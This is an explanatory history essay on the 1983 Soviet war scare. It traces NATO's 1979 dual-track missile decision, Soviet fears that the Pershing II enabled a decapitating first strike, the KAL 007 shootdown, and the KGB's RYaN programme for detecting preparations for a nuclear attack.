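# The 1983 war scare, Able Archer, and the risk that arming creates misperception

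## What did NATO decide in 1979, and what was its arming track?

The 1983 war scare was a period of heightened Soviet fear of nuclear war, from about 1981 to 1984. Its best-known moment came in November 1983, when NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, held an exercise called Able Archer 83. Staff at NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet military responded in unusual ways. Historians still disagree about how close the episode came to war.

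In its dual-track decision of 1979, NATO agreed to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and, in the meantime, to offer to negotiate them away. The deployment, which began in November 1983, is the arming track. NATO ministers wanted it to deter a Soviet attack and give Moscow a reason to bargain. Did it also create a risk they did not take into account, that Soviet leaders would mistake the deployment for preparations to attack and strike first? If so, how large was that risk?

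### The SS-20 and the American guarantee

In March 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a ballistic missile on a wheeled launcher. Its three warheads could each hit a different target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020) gives its range as 5,000 kilometres. It could hit any point in Western Europe from Soviet soil, yet its range was just short of the 5,500 kilometres at which the SALT agreements began to limit the superpowers' long-range weapons. The older SS-4 and SS-5 carried one warhead each, burned liquid fuel and took a long time to launch. NATO had no land-based missile in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union, and relied instead on bombers in Britain and missiles aboard submarines.

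Soviet motives for deploying the SS-20 are still uncertain. Burr (2009) notes in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, a collection of declassified American documents, that the papers behind the decision have not come to light. One Soviet missile tester remembered the SS-20 as a replacement for obsolete weapons. A Soviet general later claimed that it let Moscow hold all of Europe hostage, which Burr thinks was probably an exaggeration in hindsight. The general also admitted that he and his colleagues had not foreseen some of the consequences of deploying it. Arva Floyd, an analyst at the US State Department, argued in August 1979 that Soviet planners saw the missile as insurance, to be used against NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if their conventional air offensive failed to destroy them.

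Those consequences concerned the American promise to defend Western Europe, with the United States' own long-range nuclear weapons if necessary. *NATO Nuclear Forces* (Sloan, 1981), a brief for the US Congress updated until January 1983, noted that keeping this promise could mean the destruction of American society. Europeans could live with doubts about the promise while the United States was clearly ahead in such weapons, but by the late 1970s the Soviet Union had drawn level. This raised the question of whether an American president would respond to a Soviet missile attack on, say, Hamburg if doing so exposed American cities. West Europeans called the danger "decoupling", meaning that the defence of Europe might become separated from the American arsenal. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, raised the matter in a London speech in October 1977. According to Time's *Meting Moscow’s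 Threat*, he deplored a shift against the West in the "Euro-strategic balance" and urged the West to restore it.

His allies were less alarmed. British diplomats told the Americans in October 1978 that the West Germans had overreacted. A week later an American official told a West German delegation that only perceptions had changed, not the fundamental strategic situation. Walter Stützle of the West German defence ministry answered that reality had changed. President Jimmy Carter's administration was persuaded slowly, and mostly for political reasons. A State Department paper of August 1978, which Burr reproduces, described West Germany as a leading military power that denied itself nuclear weapons and had always needed periodic reassurance, some of it concrete.

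So the new missiles were meant in large part to reassure the West German government. Sloan wrote that it was misleading to explain them as a military answer to the SS-20, and that they answered it mainly in a symbolic and political sense. But to reassure the West Germans, the missiles had to be able to hit the Soviet Union, and the Soviet General Staff would judge them by the targets they could reach.

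### The decision of 12 December 1979

NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979, without France. Their communiqué (NATO, 1979) set out the arming track. The United States would deploy 108 launchers for the Pershing II, a fast and accurate ballistic missile, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar. Each missile would carry one warhead, 572 in all. The United States would also withdraw 1,000 older nuclear warheads from Europe and count the 572 new ones within the reduced total, leaving a smaller stockpile with a longer reach.

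NATO wanted both missiles for their reach, because they could strike Soviet territory from West European bases. A Soviet leader considering an attack on Western Europe would have to expect NATO to hit Soviet soil in return, and NATO would know that Moscow might then retaliate against the United States. A war in Europe could then spread quickly to both superpowers' homelands, and that risk was meant to deter anyone from starting one. NATO's planners spoke of denying the Soviet Union a "sanctuary" from which it could fire at Europe without being hit itself.

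Similar reasoning determined the size of the force. The High Level Group, the committee of NATO defence officials that drew up the plan, wanted more than a token force but kept it far below the 3,900 Soviet warheads of this class that it expected by the mid-1980s. Burr, citing the historian Raymond Garthoff, explains that a force equal to the Soviet one might suggest that NATO could fight a nuclear war in Europe alone, without the American arsenal, which was the decoupling the West Germans feared.

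All the Pershing IIs would go to West Germany, replacing an older, shorter-range Pershing. The cruise missiles would go to West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. West Germany had said it would accept missiles only if at least one other country on the continent did too. Under pressure at home, the Belgian government put off its consent by six months and the Dutch government by two years.

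On the negotiating track, the ministers backed an American offer of talks on land-based missiles of this range. They wanted equal ceilings for the two superpowers and limits that each side could verify, and they promised to re-examine NATO's needs in light of concrete results. On the arming track, the U.S. government's *US Proposal for NATO Long-Range TNF Modernization* (1979), a secret paper for the High Level Group, estimated in September 1979 that a decision by the end of that year would allow the first deployments near the end of 1983. That gave the diplomats four years to negotiate before deployment, and both sides knew the deadline.

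Allied officials disagreed from the start about how the two tracks would affect each other. The High Level Group thought that 572 missiles would give Moscow the incentive to negotiate seriously. British diplomats feared that talks might give reluctant allies an excuse not to deploy, and that NATO would be in a weak position if it negotiated early. Norway's ambassador had the opposite worry, that the new weapons would get in the way of an agreement.

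### The Geneva talks and the arrival of the missiles

On 6 October 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, tried to prevent the decision by offering to reduce his medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed nothing new. When NATO went ahead, his government declared that the decision had destroyed the chance of talks. On 24 December Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. Burr reports that some in Moscow regarded the NATO decision as the "last drop", after which they had nothing to lose by invading. Carter then asked the Senate to suspend work on the SALT II treaty. Brezhnev relented on talks in July 1980, during a visit by Schmidt. Preliminary talks opened in Geneva that October but closed about a month later, after Ronald Reagan had defeated Carter.

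Reagan announced his position on 18 November 1981, twelve days before full negotiations opened in Geneva. Under his "zero option", the United States would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped every SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. According to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, Schmidt's government lobbied for the proposal in order to weaken the West German peace movement, while hawks in the Pentagon supported it because they expected it to produce deadlock.

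Under the zero option, Moscow would have had to give up missiles in the field for missiles that the United States had not yet deployed, and that West European protesters might stop anyway. The two sides also could not agree on what to count. American negotiators started from a Soviet advantage of six to one, while Soviet negotiators included British and French weapons and American aircraft and found a rough balance. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise that became famous as the "walk in the woods". Both governments repudiated it, as Time's *A Soviet Walkout* recounted. During 1983 the United States proposed several interim solutions short of zero. On 26 October 1983 Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev the year before, offered to cut the SS-20s facing Western Europe from 243 to about 140 if NATO cancelled its whole deployment.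 He threatened to leave the talks if the deployment began on schedule.

The Soviet Union was also arming while it negotiated. At the last session, Nitze told Kvitsinsky that the SS-20 force in Europe and Asia had grown during the talks from about 140 missiles to about 360. In 1979, the U.S. government had projected 297 missiles for 1985.

The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, on 14 November 1983. The Soviet delegation stayed in Geneva because the vote that mattered most to Moscow, in the West German parliament, had not yet taken place. Schmidt's coalition had broken up in autumn 1982, partly over the missiles, and more than four million West Germans had signed an appeal against them. His successor, Helmut Kohl, still supported deployment. Parliament approved it on the evening of 22 November by 286 votes to 225, with one abstention, according to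 the Bundestag's official record. Newspapers printed the provisional count of 286 to 226. The motion, the Bundestag's *Durchführung des NATO-Doppelbeschlusses vom 12. Dezember 1979 in seinen beiden Teilen* (1983), endorsed both tracks. Its sponsors reasoned that deployment would take several years and that negotiators could still limit or reverse it.

Within 24 hours of the vote, Time reported, American transport planes had brought nine Pershing IIs to Ramstein air base in West Germany. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the missiles reached the army base at Mutlangen on 26 November. They were due to be ready for use by the end of the year. On 23 November Kvitsinsky ended the Geneva talks after 25 minutes and refused to set a date for more. The next day Andropov announced that he would resume SS-20 deployments in Europe, speed up the stationing of shorter-range missiles in East Germany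 and Czechoslovakia, and counter the threat to Soviet territory with new weapons at sea. Talks resumed only in March 1985 and led to a 1987 treaty that abolished this whole class of missile.

Able Archer 83 ended on 11 November, three days before the first cruise missiles arrived in England and more than a week before the first Pershing II reached West Germany. Anyone in Moscow who feared these missiles during the exercise therefore feared weapons that were about to arrive.

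### The strike that Moscow might fear

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, which requires that enough weapons survive an attack, along with someone who has the authority to fire them. A decapitating strike is a first strike on leaders and command posts, meant to prevent any order to retaliate from going out. It may need only a few missiles if they are fast and accurate enough.

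Pre-emption means attacking because a state believes the other side is about to attack. In a preventive attack, the state sees no enemy attack coming but expects to be weaker later. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the attack lands. This saves the missiles from a first strike but leaves only minutes to check whether the warning is correct.

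In the Soviet Union, the Politburo, the small committee that led the ruling Communist Party, made such choices. The General Staff drew up the war plans and directed the armed forces. The KGB, the state security service, gathered intelligence abroad; Andropov had run it for fifteen years before he became leader. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, had agents throughout West Germany and passed much of what they learned to the KGB.

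The Soviet misperception that NATO's planners had in mind was overconfidence. In a September 1979 paper, the U.S. government wrote that the new missiles were meant to reduce the risk that Soviet leaders would believe, "however incorrectly", that they could strike Western Europe from a sanctuary without a credible response. The declassified text does not give comparable attention to the risk that Soviet leaders would think NATO was preparing to attack. It lists the Pershing II's accuracy and its ability to hit hardened and "time-urgent" targets among the missile's merits. It also records the High Level Group's view that a missile did not need enough range to reach Moscow, but should not be ruled out for having it.

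A 1978 American interagency review had warned that deploying missiles without an arms control offer could cause a serious downturn in East-West relations. But its study of Soviet counter-moves was narrow, and Burr notes that it left out the effect on wider superpower relations. Censors have cut much of these papers, so someone may have raised the danger in a passage that is still secret.

Officials in Washington knew of the danger before the missiles arrived. The Soviet government had been saying publicly that the Pershing II was a "first-strike" weapon that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. In his brief for Congress, Sloan found this charge partly right. The planned force could not destroy a significant share of Moscow's strategic weapons, but it could threaten Soviet command and control. The Soviet government also threatened to adopt launch on warning if NATO deployed the missiles,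 which Air & Space Forces Magazine treats as an attempt to frighten West Europeans. Western officials could easily dismiss the first-strike charge because it was so useful as Soviet propaganda, whether or not anyone in Moscow believed it.

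## Why did Soviet leaders fear a decapitating first strike?

### How much warning Moscow would get

On 11 January 1983 Yuri Andropov, who had led the Soviet Union for two months, met Hans-Jochen Vogel, the Social Democratic candidate for West German chancellor. According to a summary of the Soviet record by the National Security Archive (2018), a private research group, Andropov said that a missile from the United States took thirty minutes to reach the Soviet Union and that a Pershing II would take close to six.

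*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, reprints a KGB cable from the following month with a similar calculation. Once Soviet crews had detected a launch from the United States and worked out where the missiles were heading, they would have about 20 minutes to respond. This implies that the KGB allowed about ten minutes for detection and tracking. It put the Pershing II's flight time at four to six minutes, so the missile would land before the crews had finished tracking it if they took as long as before.

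A missile would probably have needed more than six minutes to reach a target as distant as Moscow. On the path that needs the least launch speed, a ballistic missile flies for roughly √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s². That gives about ten minutes for 1,800 kilometres, the range that Washington announced for the Pershing II. A flatter path is quicker but requires a more powerful missile. Andropov did not make up the six-minute figure, though. Fischer notes that Western estimates also gave four to six minutes.

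*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), gave a more careful estimate. The board was made up of outsiders whom the White House had appointed to advise on intelligence. Until about 1981, Soviet radars could give some 13 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes and a little over 15, respectively. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II then probably cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, less than the 13 minutes the older radars had given for missiles from the United States.

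A warning is useful only if someone with authority can act on it. PFIAB thought that no more than three Soviet politicians could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that the General Secretary, the head of the Communist Party, could do so alone if time was very short. Even if the attack was launched from the United States, he would usually have no more than ten minutes to decide, while officials hurried him to a bunker. Soviet missiles could not be launched without codes that only the top leaders could release.

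About 95 per cent of the Soviet Union's silo-based missiles could launch within minutes, and in exercises some left their silos within three minutes of the order. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told American interviewers that a launch order took 13 seconds to reach every site. The rest of the arsenal was far less ready. No bombers stood on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were on patrol or in transit. Retaliation therefore depended heavily on whether a few elderly men in Moscow could give the order, and three of them died in office as General Secretary between November 1982 and March 1985.

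### Could a Pershing II reach Moscow?

Moscow is about 2,030 kilometres from the Pershing II base at Mutlangen, in southern West Germany. With its announced range of 1,800 kilometres, the missile could hit Minsk, Kiev and Smolensk, along with many Soviet headquarters and airfields, but not the Kremlin. Soviet specialists put its range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow. According to PFIAB, Warsaw Pact sources also believed that it could land within 30 metres of its target and that its warhead could burrow into the ground, as it would need to do to destroy bunkers.

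The case for fearing a decapitating strike by the Pershing II depends on which range a Soviet planner believed. With the American figure of 1,800 kilometres, the missile was a serious threat to Soviet forces in a European war, but with a range of 2,500 kilometres it could also kill the leaders who had to order retaliation. The true range was secret, so a planner who accepted the American figure would have been trusting an opponent's press statement on a matter of the leadership's survival. NATO's planners had also declined in 1979 to rule out a missile that could reach Moscow.

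The cruise missiles could reach Moscow, though they were much slower. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry, later said why the Pershing II stood out. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said it could not reach most Soviet missiles, so its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. By this reasoning, the missile's limited range made it look more threatening. An American assurance that it was meant to deter an attack on Western Europe would have relied on good intentions that Kataev and his colleagues doubted.

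Kataev also worried that NATO might have to fire the missiles early in a war or lose them, because they stood close enough to the front for Warsaw Pact troops to overrun. Soviet commanders who expected this had a reason to destroy the missiles first. That reason would have held whatever the missiles' range, and even if the commanders thought a surprise American attack was impossible.

### The rest of the American build-up

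On 20 October 1983 Marshal Dmitri Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, spoke to the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers in East Berlin. They had met to discuss the new American missiles in Western Europe, according to the *Protocol of the extraordinary meeting of the Committee of Ministers for Defense* (1983) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. In the archive's translation of his speech, Ustinov described America's new nuclear systems, "both strategic and medium-range", as means for a first strike, the "decapitation strike". He began with the long-range weapons: the MX, a large land-based missile; the Trident missiles, on 24 submarines; and bombers armed with cruise missiles. Together they would raise the number of American strategic warheads from 11,000 to about 16,000. He then turned to the Pershing II and the cruise missiles for Europe, which he presented as part of the same strategy.

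Soviet fears of a decapitating first strike extended to the entire American programme. In the Soviet worst case, the Pershing IIs would hit command posts in the first minutes. The MX and the D-5, a later and more accurate Trident, would destroy Soviet missiles in their silos before the order to launch them arrived. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) reported that Soviet analysts thought the MX and D-5 far more capable than retaliation required, and concluded that the United States was building a first-strike force.

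Ronald Reagan added the last reason for this fear on 23 March 1983, when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from the ground and from space. Even a system that let many missiles through in a full Soviet attack might stop the few that survived an American first strike. Four days later Andropov called the plan a bid to disarm the Soviet Union and accused Reagan of devising new ways to start a nuclear war and win it. Fischer observes that Andropov broke a taboo by citing the numbers and capabilities of American weapons in the Soviet press. In private, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, told an American journalist that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms for a generation or two.

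Most of these systems did not exist in 1983. The MX entered service in 1986 and the D-5 in 1990, and no missile shield was close to deployment. A Soviet leader who believed the worst case therefore had more grounds to fear the later 1980s than the coming winter. That fear could tempt a state into a preventive attack, but it was not evidence that an enemy strike was near.

Some Soviet officials, however, thought the danger already existed. Sergei Tarasenko, a senior adviser in the Foreign Ministry, told a conference in 1993 that his superior had shown him a top-secret KGB paper in late 1983. In it, the KGB reported that the United States had prepared everything for a first strike and might begin with a "surgical strike" on Soviet command centres. Tarasenko had to suggest a political response, and he and his colleagues proposed leaking word that Moscow knew of the plans and had taken precautions.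 Fischer takes the story as proof that the leaders thought the risk of attack had risen. The story also shows officials turning a fear they apparently held into a public message, so a Soviet statement could be both sincere and propaganda.

### The memory of June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and took the Red Army by surprise, although Stalin had received many detailed warnings. He assumed Hitler would not attack without an ultimatum or while still at war with Britain, and dismissed contrary reports as disinformation. Fischer calls this a failure of analysis, because the intelligence services had collected what Stalin needed to know.

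The Soviet leaders of the early 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941 as young men. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who succeeded Ogarkov in 1984, summed up Soviet military doctrine for a colleague as "1941 shall not be repeated". People who draw that lesson would rather believe ten false alarms than ignore a real one. That is sensible when a false alarm does little harm, but with nuclear weapons on short notice, a false alarm could do as much harm as a real attack. Younger KGB officers abroad tended to discount the threat, which Fischer suggests was because they had no memory of 1941. Soviet propagandists also used the memory to rally the public, so an official's mention of 1941 does not prove that he was afraid.

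### Firing first or firing on warning

The Soviet General Staff had a plan for launch on warning, or something close to it. Vitalii Tsygichko, one of its analysts, recalled that the plan was revised every six months and called for firing all the silo-based missiles while an American attack was under way. The missiles would hit airfields, ports, command posts and the American economy. The planners saw no point in aiming at American silos, which they assumed would be empty by then.

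Such a plan requires time to detect the attack, decide and send the order. If Pershing IIs could kill the decision-makers within eight minutes, Moscow had three options. It could authorize generals in advance to launch. PFIAB suspected that Ogarkov was hinting at this in his articles, but found no evidence that the politicians had agreed. Moscow could also absorb the attack and hope that somebody with the codes survived, or it could strike first.

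Soviet officers had long favoured striking first once they judged a nuclear war unavoidable. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), they wrote that whichever side launched its massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage. In their exercises, a conventional war in Europe regularly turned nuclear when Soviet forces saw a large NATO strike coming and fired before it. The Soviet government had publicly promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Andropov praised that promise to his allies in January 1983. But in August 1981 Leonid Brezhnev had secretly met each Warsaw Pact leader in the Crimea to sign an agreement that let Moscow order their forces to war without consulting them. One of the scenarios it covered was pre-empting an American surprise attack.

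American officials tended to play down this fear. In the 1990s a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the interviewers concluded that the Soviet leadership had never ruled out a pre-emptive strike. They warned that an American move in a crisis could have provoked one.

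In a February 1983 cable about RYaN, its programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, the KGB wanted early warning so that Moscow would have time for "retaliatory measures". Fischer doubts that this meant retaliation, because a government with reliable warning of an attack would gain little by waiting for the missiles to land. He thinks the high command probably meant to destroy the Pershing IIs before they were launched. This is an inference from the cable's wording, as no Soviet order to this effect has surfaced.

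In his memoirs, quoted by the National Security Archive, General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff recalled that Soviet forces rehearsed what he called a pre-emptive strike in the exercise Zapad 83 ("West 83"). They assumed they had reliable information that the enemy had decided to launch a surprise attack, and they responded with offensive operations to disrupt it. Varennikov said they had not prepared for such a situation since the Second World War. His claim is hard to reconcile with the many earlier exercises in which Soviet forces fired first, but the new element may have been that the scenario began with a surprise attack in peacetime instead of a conventional war that escalates. Varennikov mentioned artillery and aircraft, but the quoted passage does not specify whether the Soviet strike was nuclear.

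Soviet forces were also becoming quicker to fire and harder to catch by surprise. Before 1980 the missile submarines on duty had four hours to launch after an order, and between 1982 and 1985 the navy cut this to 20 minutes. In May 1981 it told submarines under repair to be ready within 48 hours instead of eight days. The military sent nuclear-capable Su-24 bombers to East Germany, Poland and Hungary, and for the first time gave nuclear artillery to front-line troops facing NATO. In January 1983 it added a new alert condition for a surprise attack with weapons of mass destruction already in progress. Spending on military equipment rose by 5 to 10 per cent that year, apparently at the expense of civilian goods, and a tractor plant at Chelyabinsk made tank chassis for the first time since the Second World War. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015)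 highlights the PFIAB report's findings that the Soviet Union also called up more reservists, kept conscripts in service longer and stopped using the army to help with the harvest.

These measures are better evidence of fear than speeches are, because a government that wanted only to frighten West European voters had no reason to shorten a submarine's launch time in secret. But many of the steps would make sense for any military that had discovered how exposed it was, and the earliest came before the United States deployed any Pershing IIs. The measures show that Soviet commanders were preparing for a possible surprise attack, but not whether they expected one soon. Whether or not they did, quicker launches made a mistake more dangerous.

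### From the Kuril Islands to Flight 007

From early 1981, American ships and aircraft probed the edges of Soviet territory. Bombers and fighters flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, while Soviet radar crews and interceptor pilots scrambled to respond. According to a secret history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". The operations also exposed gaps in Soviet warning systems at a time when Soviet leaders feared they would have only minutes of warning before an attack.

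FleetEx 83 was the largest of these operations in the Pacific up to then. The US Pacific Fleet held it from 29 March to 17 April 1983 with three aircraft carriers, about 40 ships and 300 aircraft. Fischer reports that the fleet came within 720 kilometres of the Kamchatka peninsula, and that its submarines and aircraft practised in waters where the Soviet navy kept many of its missile submarines. Carrier aircraft also made a mock bombing run over Zeleny, a small island in the Kuril chain with a Soviet military installation. Soviet forces had occupied the island since 1945, and Japan claimed it.

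The overflight is well documented. The Soviet government protested that American aircraft had flown up to 32 kilometres into its airspace and stayed for as long as 20 minutes. According to the National Security Archive, planners on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, America's most senior officers, acknowledged that carrier aircraft "probably did pass over" the islands. The State Department still rejected the protest, because the United States did not recognise the island as Soviet. The National Security Archive dates the protest to 3 April, but Fischer cites a writer who dates the flight to 6 April, so at least one date must be wrong.

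It is less certain what happened next in the Soviet air defences. Fischer, relying on the American journalist Seymour Hersh, writes that they stayed on alert through the spring and summer and that some senior officers were removed or reprimanded. The National Security Archive adds that Andropov ordered his forces to shoot at any aircraft that crossed the border again, citing an earlier article, Fischer's *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*. In his 1997 study, Fischer more cautiously repeated a Soviet journalist's 1991 claim that the Soviet parliament had passed a law allowing local commanders to destroy any intruder, adding "if this account is accurate". Neither work reproduces an order or a law.

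In the early hours of 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, strayed off course and flew over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. Soviet air defence units had followed it for more than an hour. As it was about to leave Soviet airspace for the second time, an Su-15 fighter fired two missiles and destroyed it, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan called the attack an act of barbarism, and his administration treated it as deliberate murder.

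By the day after the shootdown, the CIA and the National Security Agency had concluded that the Soviets probably did not realise the plane was an airliner. American reconnaissance aircraft often flew a similar route, and one was in the area that night. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) reports that Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East German security minister Erich Mielke on 19 September that Soviet forces would have spared the aircraft if they had realised it was an airliner. The Soviet government lied about much else, though. The pilot admitted in 1991 that he had fired no visible warning shots and that his superiors had made him claim otherwise.

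The connection between April and September is an inference, though a reasonable one. The National Security Agency's historian called it "unthinkable", given the mood since the spring, that Soviet commanders would let another intruder go. Fischer cites a researcher who believed the commander on Sakhalin was eager to make up for April. Others blamed broken radars, and Soviet pilots might have fired without any special order. On any of these accounts, men who expected American aircraft mistook an airliner for one and had little time to find out, but they did not think they were stopping a nuclear attack.

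The episode also hardened Andropov's public position. In a statement that Soviet newspapers printed on 29 September, he blamed American intelligence for the flight and said that recent events had dispelled any illusion that Reagan's policy might improve. In December, a secret memorandum by the Defence Ministry and the KGB still described the flight as an American provocation, which suggests that his accusation was not only propaganda.

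### Reasons to doubt a literal fear of attack

The simplest objection is that 108 missiles with one warhead each could not disarm the Soviet Union, which had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons. Even a surprise attack by the whole American arsenal would have left many of these intact. PFIAB, drawing on American computer simulations, estimated that the Soviet Union could still have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that its war plans required. Soviet planners would have considered that a disaster, but it would still have meant some 1,500 nuclear explosions in the United States and allied countries. Ogarkov wrote in September 1983 that only suicides would gamble on a first strike, since the victim would always have enough weapons left to inflict unacceptable damage.

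The possibility of a decapitating strike partly answers this objection, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. But an American president would have had to risk his country's destruction on killing or cutting off every Soviet leader who could give that order, including those in bunkers, within a few minutes. A Soviet leader could reasonably fear that the Pershing II would make this gamble more tempting in a desperate crisis, but it is much harder to see why he should have expected such a strike on an ordinary day in 1983.

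Andropov seems to have seen this himself. On 11 July 1981, while he still ran the KGB, he told Mielke that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He said the Americans did not build factories and palaces to destroy them. They wanted enough military superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without a war. Miles takes the remark as evidence that Andropov trusted American leaders to understand the risks. The National Security Archive, which prints one more sentence that Miles leaves out ("Maybe I am wrong"), finds the remark ominous.

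The remark carries weight because Andropov made it in secret to a close ally, whom he had no need to frighten about missiles in West Germany. He made it less than two months after a speech to KGB officers that defectors and historians often cite as the start of the alarm. In the published passage on intelligence, he told the officers "not to miss" any enemy preparations for a nuclear strike, an instruction he could have given even if he thought an attack unlikely. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that none of the leaders he had served believed an attack could come at any moment, with the probable exception of Andropov. Andropov told him that Reagan was unpredictable.

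As General Secretary, Andropov continued to speak in private more of blackmail and accident than of a planned attack. In January 1983 he told the Warsaw Pact leaders that it was hard to tell American blackmail from a real readiness to take the final step. In June he warned Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War, that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil intent. When he gave Vogel the figure of six minutes, he also worried that the person at the American button might be a drunken sergeant or a drug addict. Shorter flight times increased the danger of accidental war even if nobody in Washington wanted one, because Soviet officers would have less time to recognise a mistake, whether an American's or their own.

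## What was RYaN, and how was it meant to detect an attack?

If Soviet leaders had only about eight minutes after a launch, they could gain time only by learning of an attack before it began. RYaN was the KGB's attempt to give them days of notice. The KGB listed the steps Western governments would have to take before a nuclear strike and told its officers abroad to watch for them. The name RYaN comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It appears in some documents as VRYaN, with the word for "surprise" added at the front.

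### From Andropov's speeches to a standing order

The idea was older than the Reagan administration. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated Stasi documents with commentaries, traces it to 1979, when a KGB research institute began work on early warning. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Vladimir Kryuchkov of the KGB said in a secret speech in late 1980 that the party had told its intelligence services not to overlook the possibility of an American missile attack.

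Andropov, then head of the KGB, turned this warning into the main task of foreign intelligence in two secret speeches. On 25 March 1981 he told KGB officers that a nuclear attacker would try to disable as many vital targets as possible with one blow, so the side that knew more about the other's preparations would gain the advantage "long before the missiles hit the target". On 25 May, with Leonid Brezhnev present, he added that general reports on Western armament were no longer enough and he wanted concrete details. The National Security Archive, which published both texts, notes that there was no evidence NATO intended such a strike. The May speech does not name RYaN, and the conference where he gave it dealt with much else. Fischer, in his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, writes that the conference's theme was to "allow no surprises" of any kind, including unrest at home.

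Andropov gave a special KGB institute until November 1981 to send the first requirements abroad, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the rush made the requirements worse. Andropov also personally pressed the Czechoslovak intelligence service. The Czechoslovak interior minister then told his own Politburo that the United States would sooner or later launch a surprise nuclear attack.

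During 1982 the KGB sent formal instructions to its stations in the United States and, within a month, sent a shorter version to those in Western Europe. When Brezhnev died on 10 November, Soviet intelligence put stations in at least two countries on alert until his burial five days later. Officers watched American installations for signs of mobilisation, apparently in case the United States took advantage of the change of leader.

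The best-known RYaN document is a directive of 17 February 1983, which KGB headquarters addressed to each station chief by name. It set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, some due by June or September. Officers had to find out where government leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. Headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, and RYaN was meant to detect the preparations in that interval. Headquarters also warned that NATO might disguise its preparations as manoeuvres. Stations had to report at least every two weeks. They had to do so even when they had nothing new, which the KGB had never required before, according to PFIAB.

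The text comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and later described alarm in Moscow during Able Archer 83. He and the historian Christopher Andrew reproduced only the first page in Russian. The rest is available only in their English translation, although KGB annual reports and documents from other Eastern European archives support the general account.

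RYaN kept growing after the tension of 1983 had passed. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the KGB had set up a new division in July to run it. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded that the KGB had earmarked 300 posts for RYaN across the whole service, 50 of them for the new division. About 15 people were to keep watch around the clock, two to a shift. The others would analyse indicators, follow the wider political and military situation, and coordinate the work.

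The programme continued after the fear that had produced it faded. In September 1987 a monthly KGB report on indicators of a sudden nuclear attack included news that medium-range missiles were to be abolished. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes RYaN as the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history and says that regular reports continued through 1991. The KGB closed it late that year, about a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

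### What the officers looked for

An indicator is an observable event that an intelligence service treats as a sign that an attack is being prepared. The KGB sorted its indicators into five areas. The examples below come from a November 1984 catalogue, which Miles summarises.

| Area | Signs of a coming attack |
|---|---|
| Politics | Secretaries arriving at unusual hours and car parks unusually full at government offices; several former presidents coming to Washington; officials suddenly leaving receptions and dinners at the same time |
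| Military | More intensive maintenance of nuclear missiles; troops receiving protective suits; large troop movements, especially with commandeered civilian equipment |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries; tighter travel limits on Warsaw Pact diplomats; Western embassies destroying documents in bulk |
| Civil defence | Spot checks on fallout shelters; large blood drives; blood banks spreading their stocks over more sites |
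| Economy | Large assets moving to banks in neutral countries such as Switzerland; mass slaughter of livestock |

Shapkin told the Stasi that the best warning would be a document or an agent that revealed the political decision to attack, and that officers should use the list of indicators only when they could not get one. He also saw that the indicators might fail, because about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness and a government planning a surprise attack could skip many of the measures on the list. He therefore wanted to keep only the signs that no attacker could avoid giving.

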